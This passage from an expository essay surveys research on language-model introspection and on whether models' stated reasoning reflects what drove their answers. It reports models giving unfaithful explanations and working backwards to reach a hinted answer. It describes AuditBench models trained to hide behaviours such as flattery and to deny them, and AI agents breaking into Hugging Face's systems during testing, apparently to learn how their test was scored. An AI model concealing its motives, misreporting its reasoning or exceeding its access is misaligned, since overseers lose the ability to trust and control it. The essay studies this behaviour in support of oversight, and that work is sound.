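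A correct report from Opus is therefore good evidence of an injection, but the lack of a report is only weak evidence against one. If researchers inject a concept in half of all trials and Opus doesn't report one in a given trial, the chance that they injected one in that trial falls only from 50% to 44%. In one failure, researchers injected the pattern for "ocean", and Opus said that it detected nothing and added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed".

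In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Opus's reply, then asked Opus whether it had meant to say that. Opus normally called the word an accident. But if Lindsey also added the pattern for "bread" to the activations from before the reply, Opus tended to accept the word as intended. It seems to have based its answer on its earlier activations as well as the text. It also claimed a word it hadn't chosen, like the people who explained why they had picked a face they had rejected.

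Lindsey sets four conditions for introspective awareness. The report must be accurate, it must depend on the state it describes, and the model must not have learned of the state by reading its own output. The model must also represent the state *as* a state of its own, for example as "a thought about dust" rather than just as an urge to write "dust". Lindsey offers only indirect evidence for this last condition. Even in successful trials, the model may confabulate further details, such as that the thought felt "overly intense".

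### Reading the input instead

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that tests like these show less than they seem to. They think evidence of introspection must meet two conditions. One is privileged access, meaning that the model couldn't have given the right answer from its input alone. The other, which they call second-order computation, resembles Lindsey's last condition and requires the model to represent its own states as such.

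Singh and colleagues first examined an experiment by Li Ji-An and colleagues, who had sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's activations. The model saw some sentences with their group labels and then labelled new ones, often correctly. Since the labels came from its activations, the model seemed able to read those activations. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the sentences' words alone, before the network had processed them in context, and the classifiers did at least as well as the model. When they based the labels on a pattern in the activations unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model did little better than it would have by always giving the most common label.

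In a similar experiment, a model predicted how strongly it would hold to a fact, such as Paris being the capital of France, when the prompt said the capital was Rome. Classifiers given only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", matched or beat the model's predictions. Similarly, observers who never saw the job applicant's file had matched the people who had read it.

Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, designed a version in which the text doesn't reveal what is being scored. A model had to repeat one neutral sentence 50 times and received a score after each repetition. The score depended on how positive its activations were, but the prompt didn't mention this. If models could read and steer their activations, the activations should have become more positive when positive activations raised the score and more negative when negative ones did. Instead, they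 tended to become more positive in both cases, and even when the scores were random. Aoki and colleagues found a few small effects in the right direction, but none were reliable.

This objection doesn't apply to Lindsey's experiment, where the text is the same with and without an injection. Singh and colleagues object instead that the model may notice only that something is odd, and that the injection is the only odd thing there. They added trials in which they left the activations unchanged but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, two openly available models that had roughly reproduced Lindsey's results with few false alarms, often reported an injection in these trials too. When the researchers added "someone manipulated the prompt" as a possible answer, Llama still tended to report an injection, and Qwen tended to say that nothing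 had happened.

A model could tell the two apart perfectly and still fail the second-order condition. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. This rule would detect many injections without representing its own states.

### What defenders can answer

A defender can say that the obsessive prompt does put the model in an unusual state, so the model correctly detects the state and only its explanation is wrong. Similarly, the students whom Schachter and Singer misled about their injections could feel their hearts pounding without knowing why. Singh and colleagues largely grant this. They say a genuine inner monitor might not identify where a state came from, and conclude only that current tests can't show that models have such a monitor.

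They also mean a demanding kind of introspection, close to Armstrong's idea of a brain that scans itself. They accept that other accounts, including Byrne's, require less. Llama might know its next word in the way Byrne describes, without scanning itself. Singh and colleagues agree that self-simulation gives a model privileged access, but say it isn't second-order.

Opus also named the concept in its successful trials, which an alarm couldn't do, but other models often detect an injection without being able to identify it. In *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), which tested models that process both images and text, Qwen3-VL-8B reported 61% of injected concepts, 9% of random patterns and nothing when there was no injection. It named the right concept only 3.3% of the time, less often than the concept appeared when the researchers injected it without asking about thoughts.

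In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue that noticing an anomaly can itself count as introspection, provided the report depends on the internal change and isn't just a direct translation of it. They added a concept at one of ten places in a text and asked three small models where it was, or whether nothing had changed. On average, the models found the right place in 44% to 66% of trials, compared with 10% for guessing among the places. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers used only the concepts that had worked best in earlier trials. Random patterns of the same size didn't work, so the models weren't responding merely to the size of the disturbance.

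Zou and colleagues also found one small group of components that affects whether the model reports a change, and another that helps select the location. After they reset the first group to its normal state, the model tended to report no change even when the second group still carried the location. This is the kind of internal evidence that Singh and colleagues ask for, but it doesn't settle the question, because a burglar alarm can also have one circuit that controls whether it rings and another that shows which room to check.

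### An observer who can read the activations

The observers discussed so far had access only to words. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) compared a model with an observer that reads its activations in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*. They altered the activations for one of nine sentences and asked the language model OLMo 3 32B which sentence's activations they had changed. The model was right 89.6% of the time, while a simple classifier that read the activations at the end of the prompt was right 99.1%.

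Early in OLMo's training, the classifier scored 98.3% while the model performed at chance. The classifier also scored 37% on an untrained network with random settings, where chance was 11%. This kind of alteration is evidently easy to detect, so a model could detect it without being able to inspect the rest of its processing. The model's accuracy also depended heavily on where the researchers made the alteration, falling to 38% when they made it a few steps further into the network.

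The classifier had an advantage because it learned from 288 labelled examples and the model had none. Models can also improve with training. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) describes earlier work in which training made models good at detecting injected concepts they hadn't encountered before, with no false alarms.

Other states may be harder to report than the position of a sentence. According to *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), language models do not report pain states that researchers inject into them. The paper also cites a finding by Martorell and Bianchi that asking a model to rate its state displaces that state.

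These results may not hold for the newest models. Opus 4.1 dates from 2025, and Zou, Singh and their colleagues used open models that were no newer. Lindsey's two most capable models did best, which suggests that later ones might do better, but capability made little difference among the other models. Lindsey also found that models couldn't do the task at all before the final training that makes them useful as assistants.

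### Where the model has the advantage

The model did best on questions it could answer by starting to do what it was asked about, such as what its next word would be or whether it would give the same answer without a hint. An observer has to learn from examples how the model tends to respond, while the model can use the process that produces the response.

That process helps less with predicting general tendencies. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) gave models a record of their own past behaviour and asked them to predict how they would behave in other tests. Their predictions correlated 0.19 with their actual behaviour, while those Claude Sonnet 4 made from the same records, as an outside analyst, correlated 0.28. The models also predicted themselves no better from their own record than from another model's. Similarly, the students' roommates made better forecasts about the students' relationships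 than the students did.

Even where a model has an advantage over observers, similar models may have it too. Li and colleagues trained several models to describe which inputs activate particular patterns inside Llama-3.1-8B. Its predecessor, Llama-3-8B, did this as well as Llama-3.1-8B itself, scoring 77 out of 100 against 76. Qwen3-8B, which is about the same size, scored 70. A Llama model almost nine times as large scored 64, or 74 when the researchers first trained a translation between the two models' activations. Having similar activations helped a model describe Llama-3.1-8B, whether or not it was the same model.

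No one observing another person has a brain similar enough to that person's to use it in this way, but someone observing a language model may have a closely related model or an exact copy. With a copy, the observer can ask for a prediction, and can also run the prompt with the hint and then without it.

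## Do a model's stated reasons match what drove it?

A researcher can run a prompt with and without a hint to see whether the hint influenced the model's answer, then check whether the model's explanation mentions it. This tests the reasons that models ordinarily give for their answers, whereas the self-prediction experiments tested their answers to special questions about themselves.

### The hint test

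The hint test has four steps:

1. A researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question and records its answer, say A.
2. She asks the question again with an added cue, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B".
3. If the model now answers B, and does so reliably, the cue was a driver.
4. She reads the model's visible reasoning to see whether it mentions the professor.

Suppose the model switches to B and writes three paragraphs of chemistry to support it. This explanation isn't faithful, because nobody who read it would guess that the model would have answered A without the cue. If the model answers A with or without the cue, it is right not to mention the professor.

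*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an early version of this test, which Miles Turpin and colleagues ran in 2023. They reordered the options in a prompt's example questions so that the right answer was always in the same place. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked the option in that place even when it was wrong, which lowered their accuracy by as much as 36%. The models' reasoning never mentioned the position of the options, just as the shoppers had said nothing about the position of the stockings.

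In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues tested newer models that write long reasoning before they answer. The researchers put an answer in the prompt as a hint, and the models usually adopted it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in about 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%.

Models sometimes invent the steps that lead to a hinted answer. Researchers at Anthropic gave a Claude model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a calculation in which an intermediate value came to 0.8, which led to 4. The researchers traced the model's internal processing and found that it had worked backwards, choosing 0.8 because it would produce 4.

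Many researchers nevertheless treat visible reasoning as an account of how a model reached its answer. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought reasoning from 2024 and 2025, and found that 217, including 14 of the 35 on medical AI, depended on this assumption for their main claims.

Barez and colleagues also cite Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava's warning that hint tests can overstate how unfaithful reasoning is. A model might take the professor's answer as a suggestion, check it properly, and report only the check. Its stated reasoning would then leave out one cause of its answer but correctly describe another. It would still mislead a reader who wanted to know whether the model would have reached B by itself.

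### Hints and newer models

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, ran the hint test on newer open models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. One set of six cues changed that model's answers to general-knowledge questions 35% of the time, and another set changed them 16% of the time. Larger models were no more faithful than smaller ones.

They then trained the models to acknowledge the cues' influence more openly. A second model read each piece of reasoning and predicted what the first model would have answered without the cue. If the prediction was wrong, the first model rewrote its reasoning to say plainly that the cue had influenced it, and the researchers trained it on the new version. They also rewarded reasoning that didn't attribute the answer to the cue when the cue had made no difference.

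Simple accuracy would be a poor way to score the second model. If a cue matters in only 16% of cases, an observer who always says that it didn't matter will be right 84% of the time. Hase and Potts instead combined two rates:

score = √(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers cleared)

An observer who always says "no influence" scores 0. One who detects 30% of the influenced answers and correctly says "no influence" for 90% of the others scores √(0.30 × 0.90), or 0.52.

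Training raised the score by about 35 points. In the example, the score would rise from 0.52 to 0.87. An observer could reach 0.87 by correctly identifying 85% of the influenced answers as influenced and 89% of the others as uninfluenced. The models could score higher while still deferring to Stanford professors as much as before, as long as they admitted it.

This openness was limited. Hase and Potts also tested predictions about ordinary changes to a question, such as asking for the least dense item instead of the most dense, and training improved these predictions by only 2 points. Training on cues that recommended an answer also didn't make models more likely to disclose cues that argued against one. The models had apparently learned to report one kind of influence rather than whatever drove their answers.

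The hint test is becoming less useful for the most capable models, because they follow hints less and less often. If a hint changes two answers in a thousand, a researcher has only two explanations to check. In 2025 Anthropic wrote of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

### Whether the written steps matter

A model's visible reasoning may mention every cue and still have little to do with its answer. Barez and colleagues therefore require a faithful explanation to be causal as well as complete. Changing a step should be able to change the answer, and the answer should depend on the steps rather than on something else.

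Models sometimes fail these requirements even when given no hint. In one example, a model miscalculates the long side of a triangle as 16 when it should be 13. A few lines later it adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" to the other sides and gets the right total, without mentioning the mistake. Following its written steps would have given the wrong answer, so the model must have obtained the 13 in some other way.

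In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took questions that a small model had answered correctly, introduced a mistake into one step of its written reasoning, deleted everything after that step, and had the model continue from there. If the model then gave a wrong answer, the written step had probably affected the outcome.

| Questions for Gemma 2 9B | Correct without changes | Wrong after a planted mistake |
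|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Harder reasoning tasks | 57.9% | 40.9% |

Jia and Mu planted different kinds of mistakes in different rows, changing numbers in the school problems and inserting false claims in the others. But when they changed numbers in harder arithmetic problems, the model gave a wrong answer 64.5% of the time, so task difficulty seems to matter much more than the kind of mistake.

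On easy questions, most of the written steps seem to have had no effect on the answer. These figures alone don't prove that, because a model might detect a wrong number in a step and correct it without writing the correction, in which case it did use the step. The models were also small and far less capable than the best ones. A small version of DeepSeek-R1, which was trained for reasoning, was less likely to be misled.

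Even when some steps matter, a reader may not be able to tell which. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured each step's importance by having a model continue many times from just before the step and from just after it. In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have set up the problem wrong and should check again, which had no effect on its chance of reaching its final answer. Later it wrote that the mistake might be in the coordinates of point A. This raised the chance from about 52% to about 94%, because the coordinates did contain a mistake.

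The two sentences look equally important. Language models that read the reasoning identified the important steps better than a simple baseline did, but far worse than would have been possible if the text had fully revealed which steps mattered. Du and colleagues trained a model specifically for this task, and it did well when the final answer was wrong but still poorly when the answer was right.

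The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so in some cases there may be no written steps to examine.

### How many errors an explanation removes

Explanations can be useful even if they are incomplete. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Harry Mayne and colleagues measure how much a model's explanation of one answer helps an observer predict its answers to similar questions. This doesn't require a cue that fools the model, so it works on the newest models too. For example:

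1. A model reads a short description of a patient, says whether he has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers pick a similar patient from the same medical data, who differs from the first in at most two respects, such as age.
3. An observer, which is another language model, sees both descriptions and the first answer, and predicts what the model will say about the second patient.
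4. The observer makes a second prediction after reading the explanation.
5. The researchers ask the model about the second patient and check both predictions.

If two patients differ only in age and the model gives a different answer for each, age affected its answers, and a faithful explanation of the first answer should have mentioned it.

The researchers chose real patients because artificial changes can produce impossible patients. They kept the differences small so that the observer could rely on the explanation without having to guess what else the model had learned.

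An observer who is already right 95% of the time can't improve by more than 5 points, however good the explanation is. Mayne and colleagues therefore calculate the share of the observer's errors that the explanation removes:

share of errors removed = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

Suppose explanations raise an observer's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.79. Out of 100 predictions, the observer used to get 30 wrong and now gets 21 wrong, so the share of errors eliminated is 9 / 30, or 30%. A share of 100% would mean that the observer could predict every answer, and a negative share would mean that the explanations made it less accurate.

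The study tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases. These included medical cases, employees who might leave their jobs, people who might earn more than $50,000 a year, and moral dilemmas about cars. Averaged over five observers, every model's explanations reduced errors, by between 11% and 37%. The weakest models' explanations reduced them least.

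Models don't always answer the same question the same way, so even perfect explanations would have left some errors. For Qwen3-32B, the explanations removed 35.6% of the errors, a little less than half of the 77.8% that an observer would have removed by knowing the model's most likely answer to every question.

Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading them. The share was about 15% for the smallest models and about 7% for the best.

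One such explanation concerned a car that would kill four men if it drove straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to drive straight. It explained that the numbers were equal, so it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". The researchers then swapped the men and the women. By that principle, the car should still have driven straight, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve and kill the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

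The first choice fits both the stated principle and a preference for sparing women, but the second fits only the preference. However, a model choosing at random would also make this pair of choices one time in four, so the researchers would have to repeat both questions many times to be sure that the preference helped drive the choices.

Explanations were least helpful for the moral dilemmas, where they removed only 6% of the errors, compared with 43% for diabetes. Models weren't generally worst at reporting motives that would embarrass them, although the moral dilemmas might suggest that they, like people, are. When models predicted people's incomes, their explanations were most often misleading about pairs that differed in education or occupation, and no more misleading than usual about pairs that differed in sex or race. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mostly have trouble describing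 how they weigh complicated factors, and aren't hiding prejudice.

### Other models' explanations

An explanation might help an observer just because it is sensible. To find out, Mayne and colleagues, who tested five families of models, replaced each model's explanation with one by a model that belonged to another family and had given the same answer. The table shows the percentage of errors removed:

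| Models answering | Own explanation | Outside explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2 | 31.2 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0 | 33.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9 | 31.7 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2 | 28.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9 | 30.2 |

A model's own explanations were always better than an outside model's, by 1.7 to 4.3 points, even when the outside model was more capable. Some models could consult the reasoning they had written before answering, which may account for part of the difference. The Gemma models, which had written no such reasoning, had the smallest advantage.

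However, the outside explanations provided between 88% and 95% of the benefit. An observer would therefore have learned most of the same things from another capable model's explanation, such as that chest pain during exercise suggests heart disease. Similarly, Nisbett and Bellows had found that observers who had never seen a job applicant's file gave the same reasons as the people who had read it.

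The small remaining advantage is weaker evidence of privileged access than it seems. The outside model had made the same decision and was explaining its own reasons, not the first model's. If a friend and I both order fish, my reasons may differ from his even if I know him well. An outside model that had studied hundreds of the first model's answers might have explained them better than the first model did.

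### A function with misleading names

A patient's description lists a few features, and a model that explains its diagnosis only has to say which of them mattered. In an ordinary conversation, any word in the prompt might matter. Adam Karvonen and colleagues studied such cases in *Would this change your answer?*, using a procedure with four steps:

1. They ran a model on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collected 30 responses to each.
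2. Another model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, read the responses and picked out unexpected behaviour.
3. It edited the prompt in 5 to 15 different ways and collected new responses to see which edits changed the behaviour.
4. A separate judge checked how well these experiments supported its explanation.

In one conversation, a user asked Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, to explain an animation program. The program's function randomNum(max, min) picks a random whole number from 0 to one less than max, then adds min. For randomNum(10, 2), it adds 2 to a number from 0 to 9, so the result is between 2 and 11. Gemma's explanation gave the range as 2 to 9.

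Gemma made a mistake about the range in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigating model renamed the two numbers "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30. The names "upper" and "lower" also produced the mistake, while "multiplier" and "offset" didn't. Gemma evidently relied on what the names suggested instead of working through the arithmetic.

In another case, a model turned a light comedy into a story of psychological decline because of the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". When the investigator changed the phrase to "I love being accepted", the story remained a comedy.

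These experiments gave Karvonen and colleagues thousands of edits with known effects, which they used to test whether an observer could predict those effects. The observer, Claude Opus 4.8, read a conversation and a claim such as "renaming the parameters would change this behaviour", and estimated how likely the claim was to be true. A claim counted as true if the edit had changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15 points. The false claims weren't easy to dismiss, because the investigator had considered each one promising enough to test.

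### Tools that read activations

Karvonen and colleagues also gave the observer tools for looking inside the model, to see whether its predictions would improve. They tried three:

- an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations;
- a natural-language autoencoder, which describes a set of activations in ordinary sentences;
- a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into a list of separate features, each with a short label.

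None of the tools made the observer more accurate than it was with the conversation alone. Replacing Opus with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made no difference, and neither did having another model search overnight for better ways to use the tools.

The observer did use what it learned from them. They sometimes led it to the right answer, but about as often they misled it or missed the relevant fact. They usually described both the thing that the edit would change and the behaviour, for instance the names of the parameters and the stated range, but they hardly ever indicated that one caused the other. For the natural-language autoencoder, an explicit causal statement appeared for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. Similarly, someone who could read the tenant's thoughts while she viewed a flat might find that she was thinking about the rent, the light and the noise, but still not know which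 of them made her sign.

The researchers let the observer read the activations but not alter them. Altering them would have come close to running the experiment whose result the observer was supposed to predict.

Such tools have done better at finding behaviours that researchers deliberately trained into a model. For *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), researchers built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country. They also trained the models not to admit these behaviours. A language model acting as an investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

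Some of the models had learned their behaviour by reading invented documents about it, and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. For these models, five tools that read or altered activations raised the investigator's success rate from 40.2% to an average of 46.9%. For models that had learned from examples of the behaviour, these tools made hardly any difference. Across all the models, the best tool used another model to write many different openings for the model under investigation to complete. It raised the success rate from 35.5% to 58.0% without looking inside the model.

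Karvonen and colleagues suggest why planted habits are easier to find. A model trained to keep a secret word may have that word active internally even when nothing in the conversation refers to it, so an investigator can look for a concept that doesn't belong. But when Gemma misread the function, the cause was visible in the prompt, and nothing in Gemma's activations was out of place.

Despite these results, activations may still contain information about causes. The tools may be missing it, or researchers may need to study how a model's parts are connected as well as what is active at one moment. The work on the trigonometry problem traced such connections and revealed that the model had reasoned backwards, but tracing them takes a lot of effort for each example.

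### Why the results differ

Karvonen and colleagues also trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on the results of the experiments. One copy of Qwen learned to predict how edits would change Qwen's own behaviour, and Llama learned to predict the same thing from the same data. The researchers repeated this with the roles reversed. In both cases, the model that predicted its own behaviour did no better than the other model.

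This seems to conflict with Mayne and colleagues' finding that models explain themselves better than outsiders do, but the outsiders in the two studies knew very different amounts about the model they were explaining. Karvonen and colleagues' outsider was a proper matched observer because it had learned from the record of the other model's behaviour. Mayne and colleagues borrowed explanations from outside models that had learned nothing about the model they were standing in for. A model's advantage of a few points over such outsiders could easily disappear once they have some experience of it.

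The studies also differed in what drove the behaviour. Mayne and colleagues' models chose among listed features, as did the people who chose between rental homes. Karvonen and colleagues looked for unexpected behaviour, which often had causes that nobody would offer as a reason, such as the name of a parameter. People are good at reporting the first kind of cause but bad at reporting the second, and the same may be true of models.

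A third difference is how much help the observers needed. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked models yes-or-no questions, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a car, then changed a detail, such as specifying a sports car. Explanations raised a weaker observer's accuracy in predicting the new answers by about 31 points, but raised it by only about 15 for a stronger observer, which could already predict many of the answers without them. People also predicted better with explanations. Mayne and colleagues used fairly small models as observers, whereas Karvonen and colleagues mostly used Opus 4.8, which may have had less to learn from a model's explanations or a tool's output.

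Hong and Roth's result may also help to explain another of Karvonen and colleagues' findings. They trained models to explain their behaviour in their own words, and the explanations were confident and specific but often wrong. They still helped weak observers, which had been predicting badly, but misled strong observers into giving up correct predictions.

Neither study settles whether models have special knowledge of their reasons. A better test would first let an outside model study a record of the diagnosing model's past diagnoses. Both models would then explain the same new diagnoses, and observers would use each set of explanations to predict the diagnosing model's behaviour. If that model's own explanations still led to better predictions, the outside model's lack of experience with it could not account for the difference.

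### A motive that conduct left open

Investigators can't always edit the situation and run it again. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The break-in fits at least two motives: the agents might have wanted to find the answers to their test or to learn how it was scored.

OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate: two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand the scoring. They based this on the agents' messages to each other and on the visible reasoning from about 1,300 runs. Many of the agents were already convinced their tasks were impossible, so they would have had little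 reason to look for answers.

The messages and reasoning are also the agents' own accounts of their aims, so this evidence is partly self-report. But the agents wrote them while working, not to justify themselves to an investigator. Ryle thought unguarded talk of this kind was the best evidence about a person's mind.

It still isn't conclusive, because a model can leave a driver out of its reasoning, as the hint test shows. Wijk and colleagues couldn't query the main model involved, so they couldn't change something and see how the model responded. Otherwise, they might have put new agents in a sealed copy of the original setting, told them exactly how the test was scored, and checked whether the agents lost interest in the data. They also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

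### Four kinds of evidence for a stated reason

Suppose a bank uses a language model to assess loan applications. The model recommends refusing an applicant and gives her low income as the reason, but the bank suspects that her postcode led to the recommendation.

The bank can use the model's statement to decide which facts in the application to check first. But the statement is weak evidence that income mattered, because almost anyone would give low income as a reason for refusing a loan, whatever had led them to refuse it. If the model had instead given a spelling mistake in her address as the reason, common opinion about loans wouldn't explain the answer, and the bank should take it more seriously. The bank also has to consider how the developers trained the model. The models in *AuditBench* learned to stop admitting to their hidden behaviour but kept behaving the same way, so a developer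 could presumably train a model to stop mentioning postcodes without stopping it from using them.

The model's past decisions can show how often it refuses people with low incomes. But if most of those people live in the same few postcodes, either income or postcode could explain the refusals. The bank could look for past applicants with similar incomes and different postcodes, much as Mayne and colleagues looked for similar patients. If the model treated these applicants differently, the bank would have good grounds to doubt the stated reason, though the applicants may also have differed in some way the bank overlooked.

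The bank can avoid that problem by editing the application itself. If it changes only the postcode and the model now usually recommends the loan, the postcode was a driver. The bank needs to run each version many times, as Karvonen and colleagues did, because a single changed answer could be due to chance. It also has to make sure the edit changes only one thing, because a new postcode might clash with the name of the town, and the model might react to that error.

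An edit that changes nothing is harder to interpret. Imagine that the model refuses anybody who has a low income *or* lives in certain postcodes:

| Version of the application | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Original: low income, listed postcode | Refuse |
| High income, listed postcode | Refuse |
| Low income, different postcode | Refuse |
| High income, different postcode | Lend |

If two facts in an application were each enough for a refusal, changing only one at a time would leave the refusal in place, so neither would count as a driver. The bank would have to change both together to discover their influence. An application with a hundred facts has 4,950 pairs to try, and edits can reveal only the influences that somebody thinks to test.

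Edits also don't show *how* the postcode mattered. The model might treat it as a sign of wealth, or of race. The bank could learn more from further edits, such as adding the value of the applicant's savings, but it may need to examine the model's internal processing. Finding that the model represents race while it reads the postcode wouldn't be enough, since it may represent many things that don't affect its recommendation. Researchers would have to run another counterfactual test, this time on the activations instead of the prompt, by altering that representation and seeing whether the recommendation changed.

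To do that, they must first know which pattern of activations represents race. They usually find it by comparing activations from texts that mention race with activations from texts that don't, so they rely on already knowing what the texts say. If the pattern also represents something else, such as poverty, changing it will give a misleading result. This kind of check is easier to run on a model than on a person, but it raises the same calibration problem as a brain scan for pain.

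The refusal may be justified even if edits show that the postcode led to it, since the applicant's income could still be too low under the bank's own rules. Low income would then be a good reason for the model's recommendation, even though it didn't cause it.
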